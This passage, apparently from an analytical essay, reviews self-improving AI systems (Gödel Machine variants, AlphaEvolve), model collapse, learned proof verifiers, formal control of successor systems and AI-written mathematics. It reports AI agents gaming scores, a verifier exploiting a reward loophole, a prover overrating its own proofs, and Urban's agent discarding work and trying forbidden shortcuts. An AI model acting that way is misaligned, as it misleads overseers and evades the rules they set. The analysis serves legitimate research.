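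Suppose the champion has solved 20 of the 27 easy lemmas, or 74 percent, and the system retires six of them. It replaces the first with a competition problem, which leaves 19 solved out of 26. That is still above 70 percent, so it replaces the second with a competition problem too, and then the third and fourth. The champion's record is now 16 out of 23, just under 70 percent, so the system replaces the last two with other easy lemmas. This rule keeps the test from getting much harder all at once.

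A score of 40 percent on a hard set of problems may be better than 50 percent on an easy one, so the system also needs a common scale. It runs the champion again on the new set and multiplies all scores on that set by the factor that restores the champion's old score. If the champion falls from 40 to 32 percent, the factor is 1.25, and a new agent that solves 36 percent gets an adjusted score of 45 percent. The factors compound, and after 15 generations their product had reached 3.17.

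### What the Lean agents achieved

Li and colleagues tested selected agents on miniF2F's 244 test problems, which the system never used to choose parents. The seed solved 12.7 percent (31 problems), and the best agent, from generation 15, solved 45.1 percent (110). In a second run, the 76 problems stayed the same for all 15 generations. The two highest-scoring agents from that run solved 32.0 and 26.6 percent of the test problems.

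The researchers conclude that harder problems kept pushing agents to improve, whereas the fixed set mostly rewarded small repairs once agents had mastered part of it. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. An agent from generation 2 of the changing run solved 38.9 percent of the test problems (95), more than either agent from the fixed run. At that point the factor was only 1.11, so the problems had barely changed. At least half of the final gap between the runs may therefore be unrelated to harder problems. The researchers also tested nine agents from the changing run and only two from the fixed one, which gave the changing run more chances to produce a high score.

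Most of the gains came early, which also matters for an intelligence explosion. The best agent solved 79 more test problems than the seed, but 64 of those gains came by generation 2, and the next 13 generations added only 15. On the adjusted scale, the generation-15 agent appears about 40 percent better than the generation-2 agent, but it solved only 16 percent more test problems. In one generation, the agent with the best score on the changing set solved just 29 test problems, two fewer than the seed.

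The winning procedure was a simple loop in which the agent writes a complete proof, reads Lean's error messages, and tries again a limited number of times. Most of the new tools dealt with language models' tendency to cite library theorems that don't exist. Early agents used Lean to check whether a theorem's name existed before using it. Later ones checked names in batches, stored the results, and put the exact statements of real theorems into the prompt.

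More retries helped only up to a point. An agent that allowed itself 10 attempts solved 37 percent of its 76 problems, one that allowed 12 solved 26 percent, and one that allowed 20 to 25 solved three problems in total. Long histories of errors filled the prompt until the model's answers were cut off or timed out.

The agents rarely learned to break a theorem into lemmas, which is how the strongest hand-designed systems work. Several considered it, and one wrote out the fix it needed to check lemmas separately, but dropped the idea as too large a change and improved its tools instead. A later agent did plan lemmas, prove them and try to assemble the theorem, but the lemmas often didn't fit together. Only finished theorems earned any score, so an agent halfway to a better method scored no higher than one that had never tried it. The search therefore favored quick repairs over a redesign that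 would have needed several steps to raise the score.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each version only once, so they could not measure how much luck affected the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers to borderline problems also varied even with its randomness turned off. Their best agent solves far fewer of the test problems than Goedel-Architect, a hand-designed system that solves 99.2 percent of them with a different model. They suggest longer runs, larger populations or a reward for verified lemmas.

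The seed also gets only one attempt at each problem while the later agents get several, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of extra attempts from that of other changes. A basic retry loop, which a person could have written in an afternoon, would have made the seed a stronger baseline. The experiment doesn't show that the agents got better at improving themselves, either. Testing that would require a third run in which the original seed writes every edit.

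### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, made that comparison with agents that write software. Their system evaluates each edit by a benchmark score instead of a proof. Since editing one's own code is a programming task, they reason that an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself.

The first agent is a language model with fixed parameters and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from the archive. The parent reads the logs of its benchmark attempts, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tests the resulting child on 10 problems, and on 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, a set of real bugs and feature requests from Python projects, the most promising children attempt another 140.

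A child agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent. This was useful because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their own parents.

After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The new agents could view selected lines instead of whole files, replace a single piece of text, and write several solutions and have a model choose among them. The search sometimes raised the score without making the improvement the score was supposed to measure.

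The search had used only 50 Polyglot problems, on which the best agent scored 38 percent. It scored lower on the full benchmark, as expected when a system picks the best of many agents on a small test, because the top score is partly due to luck.

Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 problems |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
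| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. When the first agent wrote every edit, the SWE-bench score rose by 19 points. Letting improved agents write the edits added another 11. On Polyglot, the gains were 14 and 10 points. So more than half of each total gain came from ordinary search, in which an unchanging agent tries many ideas and keeps the good ones, and the rest came from improved agents making better edits. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the 10-point difference.

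A more direct measure supports the same conclusion. In the full system, 51.3 percent of the children on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the first agent wrote every edit, so the improved agents broke their own children less often. This is evidence of recursion, though it concerns skill at editing a small program, and the researchers leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains.

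The improvements carried over to other models unevenly. The SWE-bench agent, which had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 59.5 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the first agent scored 19.0 percent with the same model. The Polyglot agent had evolved with o3-mini as its problem solver, and it beat the first agent by only 1.2 and 1.3 points with the two Claude models. The search finds both good tool design and fixes for one model's particular weaknesses.

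Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, reanalyze the published results and describe a division of labor in which people supplied the first agent, the archive rules, the benchmark and the safety limits, and the system then produced a series of successors. They also point to two agents that tried to add the same feature, finer-grained editing. One scored 23.3 percent and the other 40.5 percent. The idea alone did not ensure a good result, so the system had to build and test each version to find out which one worked.

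### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that agents with better coding scores produce better descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025) tested this by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on a 60-problem subset of SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. Skill at coding was therefore a weak guide to skill at producing successors, much as Walsh had argued about machine learning.

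The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to build on by pooling each agent's results with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A has solved 6 of 10 problems and its descendants 8 of 20, while agent B has solved 4 of 10 and its descendants 14 of 20. A has the better individual score, but the system is more likely to build on B because B's pooled score is 18 of 30 and A's is 14 of 30. This measure correlated with the descendants' best scores at 0.78 and 0.63, after the researchers removed the results that would have made the comparison circular.

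The better guide produced only slightly better agents. The Huxley version solved 56.7 percent of the 60 problems and the Darwin version 53.3 percent, a difference of two problems. But the Huxley version used less than half as much processor time, 517 hours against 1,231, partly because it could stop testing a weak agent early.

In a longer run on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that people had screened for solvable tasks, the Huxley system raised an agent's score from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. On problems from a related benchmark not used in the search, the agent's score rose from 34.8 to 40.1 percent. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, scored 39.6 percent with the same model. The system therefore roughly matched good human design for this kind of scaffold, starting from an agent that people had already improved.

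### Letting the evaluators change

Li and colleagues' Lean agents faced harder problems over time, but the standard for a correct proof stayed the same. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), the standard can change too. The system evolves both the agents that do a task and the agents that judge the results, so it can be used for work that has no automatic test, such as writing papers.

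The system divides its search into periods so that the grading standard does not change constantly. One judge grades everything within a period. At the end, a new judge replaces it only if the new one does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded. The system then erases every score that depended on the old judge. In some experiments, the system also rewards new judges for rejecting work that the old judge had accepted.

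On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the researchers added an evolving code reviewer to the usual tests. With GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, the resulting agent solved 82.1 percent of the held-out problems, compared with 75.0 percent when the search ran without the reviewer. In a simple standard scaffold, the same model solved 68.8 percent at low effort and 83.0 percent at high effort. The evolved scaffold therefore improved the score about as much as raising the reasoning effort did.

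The results for mathematical proofs in ordinary language are weaker. A panel of three graders, including the system's own evolved grader, gave the evolved prover an average of 4.33 points out of 7 and a hand-designed prover 4.07, each with a standard error of about 0.4. Without the evolved grader, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08. The evolved prover also earned full marks less often. The grader did improve, but there is no good evidence that this led to a prover better than the hand-designed one.

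### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

All of these systems edit the scaffold but not the language model. But AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May 2025, has changed part of the process that trains its own base model. It uses Google's Gemini models to write variations on a program. According to Google Cloud, the process starts with an initial program, an evolutionary algorithm selects among the variations, and the models use the variations' evaluation scores to write the next set.

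One of these programs divided large matrix multiplications into smaller ones during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a way to divide them that made this routine 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. DeepMind researcher Alexander Novikov gave the same two figures in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*. These figures imply that the routine took up only 4 or 5 percent of training time, which limits how much time further work on it could save.

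AlphaEvolve also sped up one implementation of FlashAttention, another common routine in language models, by up to 32.5 percent. Google DeepMind says optimizing such a routine now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. AlphaEvolve's improved scheduling recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide.

Gemini models helped to shorten the training of Gemini models, which is a very small first step into loop 4. Shorter training doesn't produce a more capable model unless the laboratory uses the saved time for more training, and a 1 percent saving allows little more. If every round saved another 1 percent, it would take 69 rounds to halve the training time. The gain in engineers' time may matter more, since it could let a laboratory try more ideas in the same period. But the published figures give no evidence that a Gemini model trained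 this way is any better at finding the next improvement.

### What each system could change

In principle, a coding agent could rewrite and run the script that trains its base model. Zhang and colleagues considered this for the Darwin Gödel Machine but left it for future work because of the cost and complexity. In the table, "fixed" means that people made the choice and the system could not alter it during the search.

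| System | What it could change | Base model | Goal | Verifier | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Its concepts and heuristics, outside a small protected core | None | Fixed for each field, with guidance from Lenat | Simulations and built-in ratings, with Lenat's judgement | Fixed |
| Self-modifying Lean agents | Prompts, tools, proof procedure and self-editing code | Fixed | Fixed: solve more problems, which get harder under fixed rules | Fixed: Lean | Fixed: 15 generations of up to three new agents |
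| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code, including its tools and workflow | Fixed | Fixed: benchmark score | Fixed: the benchmark's tests | Fixed: 80 iterations |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code, as in the Darwin version | Fixed | Fixed: benchmark score | Fixed: the benchmark's tests | Fixed: 800 evaluations in the main comparison |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The code of the agents and of their judges | Fixed | Changes between periods under fixed rules | Judges change, but the examples used to choose them are fixed | Fixed search budget |
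| AlphaEvolve, in its work on Gemini | The routine it was optimizing | Fixed during the search, though later training runs became cheaper | Fixed: a faster routine | Fixed: automatic evaluation | Fixed by Google |

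## What a verifier can and cannot certify

The self-modifying Lean agents and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved because a fixed test showed which of their changes worked. The same method could produce better AI researchers only if there were a test for which researchers are better. A more basic objection to the loop is model collapse, the decline of models trained on their own output.

### Model collapse

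Suppose a model uses induction in 90 percent of its proofs and contradiction in the other 10 percent. Its developers sample ten proofs, train a new model to reproduce the mix in the sample, and repeat. The chance that none of the ten proofs uses contradiction is 35 percent (0.9¹⁰). If that happens, the next model never uses contradiction, and neither does any later one, because each model learns only from the proofs of the model before it.

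One measure of diversity is the chance that two random proofs use different methods. If a model uses one method in 90 percent of its proofs and another in the remaining 10 percent, that chance starts at 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent. According to *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (Zenil, 2026), each round multiplies the expected diversity by 1 − 1/N, where N is the sample size. With ten proofs per round, diversity halves about every seven rounds. With a million, halving takes about 693,000 rounds. Large samples therefore lose diversity slowly on average, but rare techniques can still vanish quickly. If a model uses a technique once in a million proofs, a sample of a million has a 37 percent chance of containing no example of it.

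Zenil's theorem covers models that learn from a mixture of outside data and their own output. Let P be the distribution of real data and Qₜ the distribution of the model's output in round t. The model trains on

P′ₜ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

where αₜ is the share from outside, and the next model is the one that fits a finite sample of this mixture best. If αₜ approaches zero, Zenil concludes, the model loses diversity and its average output drifts away from the real average.

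Suppose each round of training shifts the model's average by a random error of typical size 1. With no outside data, the errors add up, and the average drifts a typical distance of 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000. If a tenth of each round's data comes from outside, that data keeps pulling the average back, and the typical distance stays at about 2.3.

The theorem depends on the samples being finite. Without sampling error, the outside share could fall as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the original model's weight after n rounds would be 1/2 × 2/3 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1). The model would approach the real distribution even though the outside share approached zero.

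An earlier version of the paper presented collapse as inevitable for any system that improves itself with less and less human help. The current version drops this claim, because an autonomous system could keep gathering evidence by running its own experiments.

### What a proof checker changes

A prover can train almost entirely on its own proofs without meeting the theorem's conditions, because whether the checker accepts a proof doesn't depend on how confident the model is. Zenil explicitly exempts such systems, along with programs that learn a game by playing against themselves, because the game's rules determine who won.

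The paper also argues that a model can't recover lost information about the world by studying its own output. This doesn't limit a prover much either, because the axioms already determine which theorems follow from them. The prover needs more computation to find those theorems, rather than more information.

Zenil illustrates the value of an outside signal with 48 hidden rules, each of which generates a sequence of zeros and ones. A system sees the first eight digits, guesses the rule, and adds one digit to its evidence in each of 14 rounds. The three versions differ in where that digit comes from:

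| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on later digits | Rules identified |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own prediction | 53.8% | 1 of 48 |
| The true digit at a random position | 99.0% | 42 of 48 |
| The true digit at the position the system is least sure of | 100% | 48 of 48 |

In all three versions, the system's guesses agreed with all the evidence it had accepted, so internal consistency did not indicate progress. But the experiment makes verification look more informative than it usually is. When a system learns whether its guess of a binary digit is right, it also learns the digit, but it learns far less about what a correct proof would look like when its proof is rejected.

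A checker also doesn't preserve diversity. If induction and contradiction both produce valid proofs, the checker accepts the whole sample, and contradiction disappears as fast as it would without a checker. Something similar happened to Goedel-Prover-V2, which became more reliable late in training but less likely to find rare proofs. A rare method survives if some problems can't be solved without it, because the accepted proofs of those problems must use it. For provers, the collapse objection is therefore a reason to train on varied problems. The objection is much stronger for systems that train on plans, explanations or research ideas that haven't been independently tested.

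### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A checker certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, whatever the author of the original statement meant. Suppose a textbook asks for a proof that if n is less than 5 or greater than 7, then n is not 6. A translator carelessly turns "or" into "and":

```lean
theorem not_six (n : Nat) (h₁ : n < 5) (h₂ : n > 7) : n ≠ 6 := by
  omega
```

If a theorem assumes that a number n is both less than 5 and greater than 7, its assumptions contradict each other, so any conclusion follows from them. The command `omega`, which settles simple arithmetic, finds the contradiction, and the kernel accepts the proof. The kernel would accept the same proof if the conclusion were n = 6.

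Other mistakes turn a true statement into a false one. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The identity a − b + b = a therefore fails when a is 3 and b is 5, because the left side equals 5. A prover can waste a great deal of computation on a statement like this, but its failure gives people a reason to check the translation. The "or" mistake is harder to catch because it makes the theorem easier to prove. The search that found so many incorrect translations in existing datasets covered only unsolved problems, so it would have missed mistakes of this kind.

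Patrick Shafto's *Autoformalization and the future of math and science* suggests testing a formal definition by deriving its consequences and comparing them with what mathematicians already believe. For example, a definition of "prime" that accidentally included 1 would allow 6 to be factored into primes as 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3 and so on. This contradicts the theorem that every number has only one prime factorization, so the definition must be wrong.

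The test is harder to apply to the small lemmas inside a formal proof, which may have no informal counterpart. In one of Shafto's examples, the formal proof of a single theorem needed 39 definitions and lemmas, while the entire original paper contained 19. A system would have to translate the extra ones back into prose and work out what role each plays. Shafto lists this translation as a separate unsolved problem.

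### Which parts of AI design have an exact statement

In AI research, there is often no informal statement precise enough to translate. The exceptions are mostly in engineering. When AlphaEvolve sped up routines used in Gemini's training, the aim was for the new routine to compute the same thing as the old one:

for every input x, new(x) = old(x)

A proof of this would cover every input, including those nobody thought to test. But the statement has to allow for rounding errors. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Faster routines often add numbers in a different order, so requiring exact equality would rule out many good ones. The engineers would have to choose a tolerance ε and prove that new(x) and old(x) never differ by more than ε. They would need experiments to learn how large ε can be without harming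 training.

For other kinds of change, a proof would cover less of what matters:

| Change to an AI system | What a proof could establish | What only experience could show |
|---|---|---|
| A faster routine | Its output matches the old routine's within a set tolerance | How fast it runs on real chips |
| Training on more machines at once | The updates match those from a single machine within a set tolerance | How often the machines fail |
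| A new network design | How many operations and how much memory it needs | Whether it learns more from the same data |
| New training data | No exact copy of a test problem appears in it | Whether the model reasons better afterwards |
| The choice of the next experiment | It fits the computing budget | Whether the result is worth the cost |

Research judgement matters most in the last row. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for one of two large experiments. A good researcher picks the one that will teach the laboratory more. But the laboratory never sees the result of the other experiment, so it can't be sure even afterwards that the choice was right. It could instead ask researchers to predict the results of many small experiments and score their accuracy. This test is usable but slow, and a researcher could raise their score by proposing only experiments with predictable results.

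There is no agreed formal statement of what makes one AI system better than another. A laboratory could define "better" as solving more of a fixed set of tasks, which allows a precise claim such as "the successor solves at least 80 of these 100 tasks." But the laboratory would still have to build and run the successor to check that claim, and the result wouldn't guarantee anything about other tasks.

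Shafto considers quantum computing suited to formalization and behavioral science unsuited, because behavioral science has so little theory that it isn't clear what to formalize. AI research resembles both, since its programs are exact objects but its knowledge of why one trained model reasons better than another comes mostly from experiments.

### A verifier that learns to grade proofs

When no formal statement is available, a model might learn to grade proofs itself. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried this for proofs in ordinary language in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a language model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample of them. A complete proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof scored 0. They then trained a verifier to write a critique of each proof and predict its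 grade. The reward was 1 minus the difference between the predicted and actual grades.

This reward has a loophole, because a verifier that gives a bad proof the correct grade of 0 gets full marks even if the errors it describes don't exist. The researchers therefore trained a second verifier, called a meta-verifier, on mathematicians' grades of the critiques. They then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score for its critique. The average quality score of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof grades. However, those quality scores came from the meta-verifier, and training had rewarded the verifier for raising them.

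The same reward helped to train the model that writes the proofs. When asked to judge a proof in the same response, this model had tended to declare it correct even if the separate verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore made it grade its own work and rewarded it as follows:

reward = 0.76 × (proof's grade) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its self-grade) × (quality of its self-critique)

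The verifier grades the proof. A model that submits a worthless proof earns 0 if it calls the proof perfect and 0.24 if it accurately describes the flaws. A correct proof with an accurate self-critique earns 1.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, so the researchers automated the grading of new training examples:

1. The verifier writes several independent critiques of a proof.
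2. The model checks each critique that reports a problem several times. The critique counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough valid critiques agree on the lowest grade that any critique gave, the proof receives that grade.
4. If no critique contains a confirmed problem, the proof counts as correct. The system discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

This procedure entirely replaced human graders in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its grades agreed well with experts' grades.

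Repeated checking works well if the verifier's mistakes are independent. If each critique has a 10 percent chance of detecting a certain flaw, the chance that 64 critiques all miss it is about 0.1 percent. But if the verifier can't detect that kind of flaw, 64 critiques are no better than one. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the final model both writes and checks the proofs, so it may miss the same flaws in both roles.

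Zenil found weak evidence that related models make similar errors. Zenil compared 26 language model versions with mixtures of simple predictors on a digit-prediction task. The part of the models' behavior that no mixture could explain correlated at 0.47 between models of the same family and 0.29 between models of different families. Zenil calls this finding exploratory.

Mathematicians graded the final proofs, so the competition results don't depend on the model's assessment of its own work. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computing power. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

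DeepSeekMath-V2 is good evidence that a self-improvement loop can run without formal proofs for at least a few rounds. But mathematicians largely agree on what a complete proof is and can grade one by reading it. Nobody has a comparable collection of graded research decisions, because the grades would depend on experiments that take months or never happen.

### Whether mathematical skill carries over

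If research judgement is too hard to grade, training on mathematics might still improve it indirectly. Direct evidence about this is thin, and what Shao and colleagues report about earlier models is discouraging. Rewarding models for correct final answers, which a program can check, took them from poor results to near-perfect scores on two high-school competitions, AIME and HMMT, within a year. Yet the models still often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted wrong proofs with obvious errors. Skill at finding answers hadn't fully carried over to judging arguments about the same kind of mathematics. (The first Goedel-Prover had likewise gained on competition problems without gaining on undergraduate textbooks.)

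DeepSeekMath-V2 might transfer better, since looking for flaws in one's own work is useful in any research. But its developers' benchmarks all test mathematical proofs, so they can't show whether its self-checking carries over to other tasks, such as finding a flaw in an experiment.

Success varies even among tasks that a program can check. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark reports results for "vericoding", in which a language model writes a program together with a proof that it meets its specification. The success rate was 82 percent in the language Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. These figures don't measure how well a model trained in one language works in another, and the differences between them may come partly from the problems used. Progress can be fast where a checker exists. Tegmark also reports that success at automatic verification rose from 68 to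 96 percent in one year.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. But according to a summary of an interview with him by Tom Reed, the largest uncertainty is whether models will remain much better at tasks with easily checked answers than at "fuzzy" tasks that need judgement, intuition and long-term planning. If they do, an AI could prove theorems far beyond any mathematician's ability and still need people to decide which experiments to run.

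### New concepts and the standards for judging them

The tasks so far have a known goal. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) argues that the deepest discoveries also introduce concepts, such as negative numbers or entropy, that make it possible to state new goals. It describes two obstacles for AI. The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing and reusing new concepts instead of recombining existing ones. The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping when its value will appear only after others have built on it.

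A proof checker can't distinguish an interesting theorem or definition from a pointless one, but Cao and Yang propose a partial test. A new concept should shorten the solutions to a family of problems by more, in total, than the length of its definition. Suppose ten proofs take 100 lines each, and a 30-line definition would shorten each to 90. The total falls from 1,000 lines to 930, so the definition passes the test. With only two proofs, the total would rise from 200 lines to 210.

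They also require the concept to bring some problems within reach for the first time, given a fixed search budget. If the search can't find a solution, they count its length as infinite. But if the original total is infinite, any finite total is smaller, so the first requirement no longer limits how long the concept's definition can be. And if even one problem remains out of reach, both totals are infinite and the concept fails. Comparing lengths only for problems that were already solvable would fix both flaws.

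Cao and Yang rank AI systems on four levels:

- L0 systems answer within a given framework, without a loop of testing and revision.
- L1 systems run such a loop with a fixed verifier. Provers with proof checkers belong here, as does AlphaEvolve.
- L2 systems can add some concepts of their own, while people still supply the tasks and standards. One example is DreamCoder, which saves recurring pieces of its programs as reusable functions.
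- L3 systems would invent concepts and revise the standards by which they judge them. In July 2026, Cao and Yang knew of no system that clearly reached this level.

The verifier gap is milder when the standard is clear but getting a result is slow or expensive, as with a drug that needs years of clinical trials. It is more serious when the current standard can't measure the full value of a new concept because the problems the concept will help solve can't yet be stated. A fixed test may therefore reject an idea that would have become important.

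Even so, AI progress could accelerate before a system reaches L3. Cao and Yang cite "attention", a method that lets a network weigh different parts of its input, as a concept that changed what people could search for. Its inventors could use existing machine translation tests to show that it was useful, years before anyone knew how much would be built on it. A system with fixed tests could find such ideas, though it would miss those that make results worse before improving them.

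Human researchers face the verifier gap too. Cao and Yang point out that science partly gets around it because many people pursue ideas that look useless at the time, and they suggest that populations of AI systems might do the same. The gap is therefore a reason to expect slow and wasteful progress on some questions.

### What a proof could guarantee about a successor

Proofs may be more useful for controlling a successor than for showing that it is better. TWIML AI's summary of Szegedy's hope for "verifiable superintelligence" contrasts the informal reasoning of language models, which is prone to error and subversion, with formal systems, which allow provably correct reasoning. People could use a formally proved theorem from a machine far more intelligent than themselves without trusting the machine.

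Tegmark wants to extend proof checking to software. People would have a powerful neural network write an ordinary program and a proof that the program meets its specification. They would then run only the program, rather than putting the network directly in charge. The checker is just 300 lines of Python, so a person could read it even if the proof were incomprehensible. His team is applying the method to the messaging app Signal.

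This works when the final product is an ordinary program. In an intelligence explosion, however, the product that matters is the next AI system. If that system is a neural network, its developers would have to state the desired property in terms of its weights, and nobody knows how to write "does not deceive its developers" that way. They could more easily prove something about a fixed program that stands between the network and the outside world:

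for every output y of the network, the program carries out y only if y is on the approved list

This would hold for any network, however intelligent, and Löb's theorem would not be an obstacle because the outer program doesn't change. But the guarantee is only as good as the list. An AI that does research has to write and run new code, so the list would need broad permissions, and each one makes the theorem less useful. A mistake in the list is also more dangerous than a mistranslated theorem, because a capable system might look for harmful actions that the list allows.

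In another talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark sets the more ambitious goal of making certain harms, such as the creation of a designer pandemic, impossible under the laws of physics, even for a superintelligent adversary. To prove that a harm is impossible, someone has to describe it formally. A proof that a DNA synthesizer will never produce a sequence on a list of known pathogens doesn't cover pathogens missing from the list.

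Someone also has to describe the relevant part of the physical world, and that description may be wrong. Proofs about software usually assume that reading from memory leaves the rest of the memory unchanged. On some chips, repeatedly reading the same row of memory can flip bits in neighboring rows, and attackers have used this effect to take control of computers. Once engineers know about such an effect, they can add it to the description and prove the program safe again, but no proof can show that they have found every such effect.

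## What is seen when AI does real mathematics and AI research

By early 2026, autoformalization was cheap enough for one person to try it on a textbook. Josef Urban, who had built MaLARea, chose the 241-page part on general topology (the abstract study of continuity) in a standard text by James Munkres. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) reports that a language model wrote about 130,000 lines of formal mathematics in the two weeks to January 4, for about $100 in subscription fees. Including earlier, slower work, the total was 160,000 lines, with more than 1,500 lemmas and theorems.

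### How the topology project worked

A coding agent, usually OpenAI's Codex running ChatGPT 5.2, edited one large file. The proof checker Megalodon read the file and reported errors, and the agent tried again. Whenever the agent's screen had not changed for 60 seconds, a short script sent it the same prompt, an instruction to read a file of rules and keep working. Urban estimates that the script did this 1,000 to 2,000 times in the two weeks.

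The model's parameters never changed, so this was not expert iteration. Only the file of proofs grew.

The agent could leave a gap in a long proof with the command `admit` and come back to it later. A theorem whose own proof is complete is still unproved if it depends on a lemma with a gap. Urban therefore added a script that traced each theorem's dependencies, so the agent could see which gaps affected the most theorems. One of these gaps was the completeness of the real numbers, which the agent later proved.

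Urban put most of his effort into the rules, which reached a fourteenth version. Several record past failures. The agent once went back to an old backup and threw away 9,000 lines, more than a day's work. It sometimes wrote a placeholder or a special case where the book has a general theorem, and it preferred easy exercises to the main results. On December 31, Urban told it to finish one major theorem, Urysohn's lemma, and do nothing else. It finished the proof, but first tried various shortcuts that the rules forbade. When he later gave a similar order for the Tietze extension theorem, he told it to keep following the rules, and this worked well.

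The Tietze theorem had the longest proof. It states that a continuous function on a closed part of a suitable space can be extended continuously to the whole space. The textbook builds the extension as an infinite sum, in which each new term cuts the largest possible error by a third. To show that the sum has a continuous limit, the agent needed facts about convergence that the book covers eight sections later, but a proof in the file can cite only what comes before it. So the agent added terms one at a time. After 12 terms the error could still be 0.8 percent of its original size, and no finite number of terms would remove it. The agent spent almost four hours on this, and the proof grew from 865 lines to 5,408, before it moved the convergence material earlier in the file. The finished proof has 10,369 lines, so line counts are a poor guide to how much mathematics the project covered.

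The $100 also understates the cost. Hourly readings from a tool that prices the model's usage rose by nearly $900 over about three days. At that rate, two weeks would cost roughly $4,000. Urban wondered why the company charged subscribers so little.

Urban had ChatGPT choose 30 major results from the book and assess whether the formal theorems match them. It rated nearly all of them faithful, though he warns that its assessment may be wrong. Even so, the project is good evidence for part of link 2, the claim that useful formal statements won't run out, at least in fields with good textbooks. In 2014, Urban expected usable autoformalization to take 25 years.

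### OpenAI's new theorems

In autumn 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved problems that had been open for decades, which would add new results to mathematics, as formalizing a textbook does not. Its first announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), presented a proof that smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down in finite time. The company published a written proof and a Lean formalization.

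On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt, whereas the Navier–Stokes proof took a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars in computing.

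International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Another claimed result is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9 percent, but this isn't a success rate because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, and one family may cover more than one problem. The company also didn't publish its prompts, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

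### What outsiders have confirmed

According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean formalization. If each family has one main result, about 156 families have a formalization, and the other 216 or so depend on arguments that no proof checker has examined. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. The independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

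Even a correct Lean proof may not verify the argument in the accompanying paper. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (*Hindustan Times*, 2026) describes a study by a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. This is a milder fault than a mistranslated theorem, because the result probably stands. But a mathematician who studies the paper to learn why the theorem is true is reading an argument that Lean has not checked.

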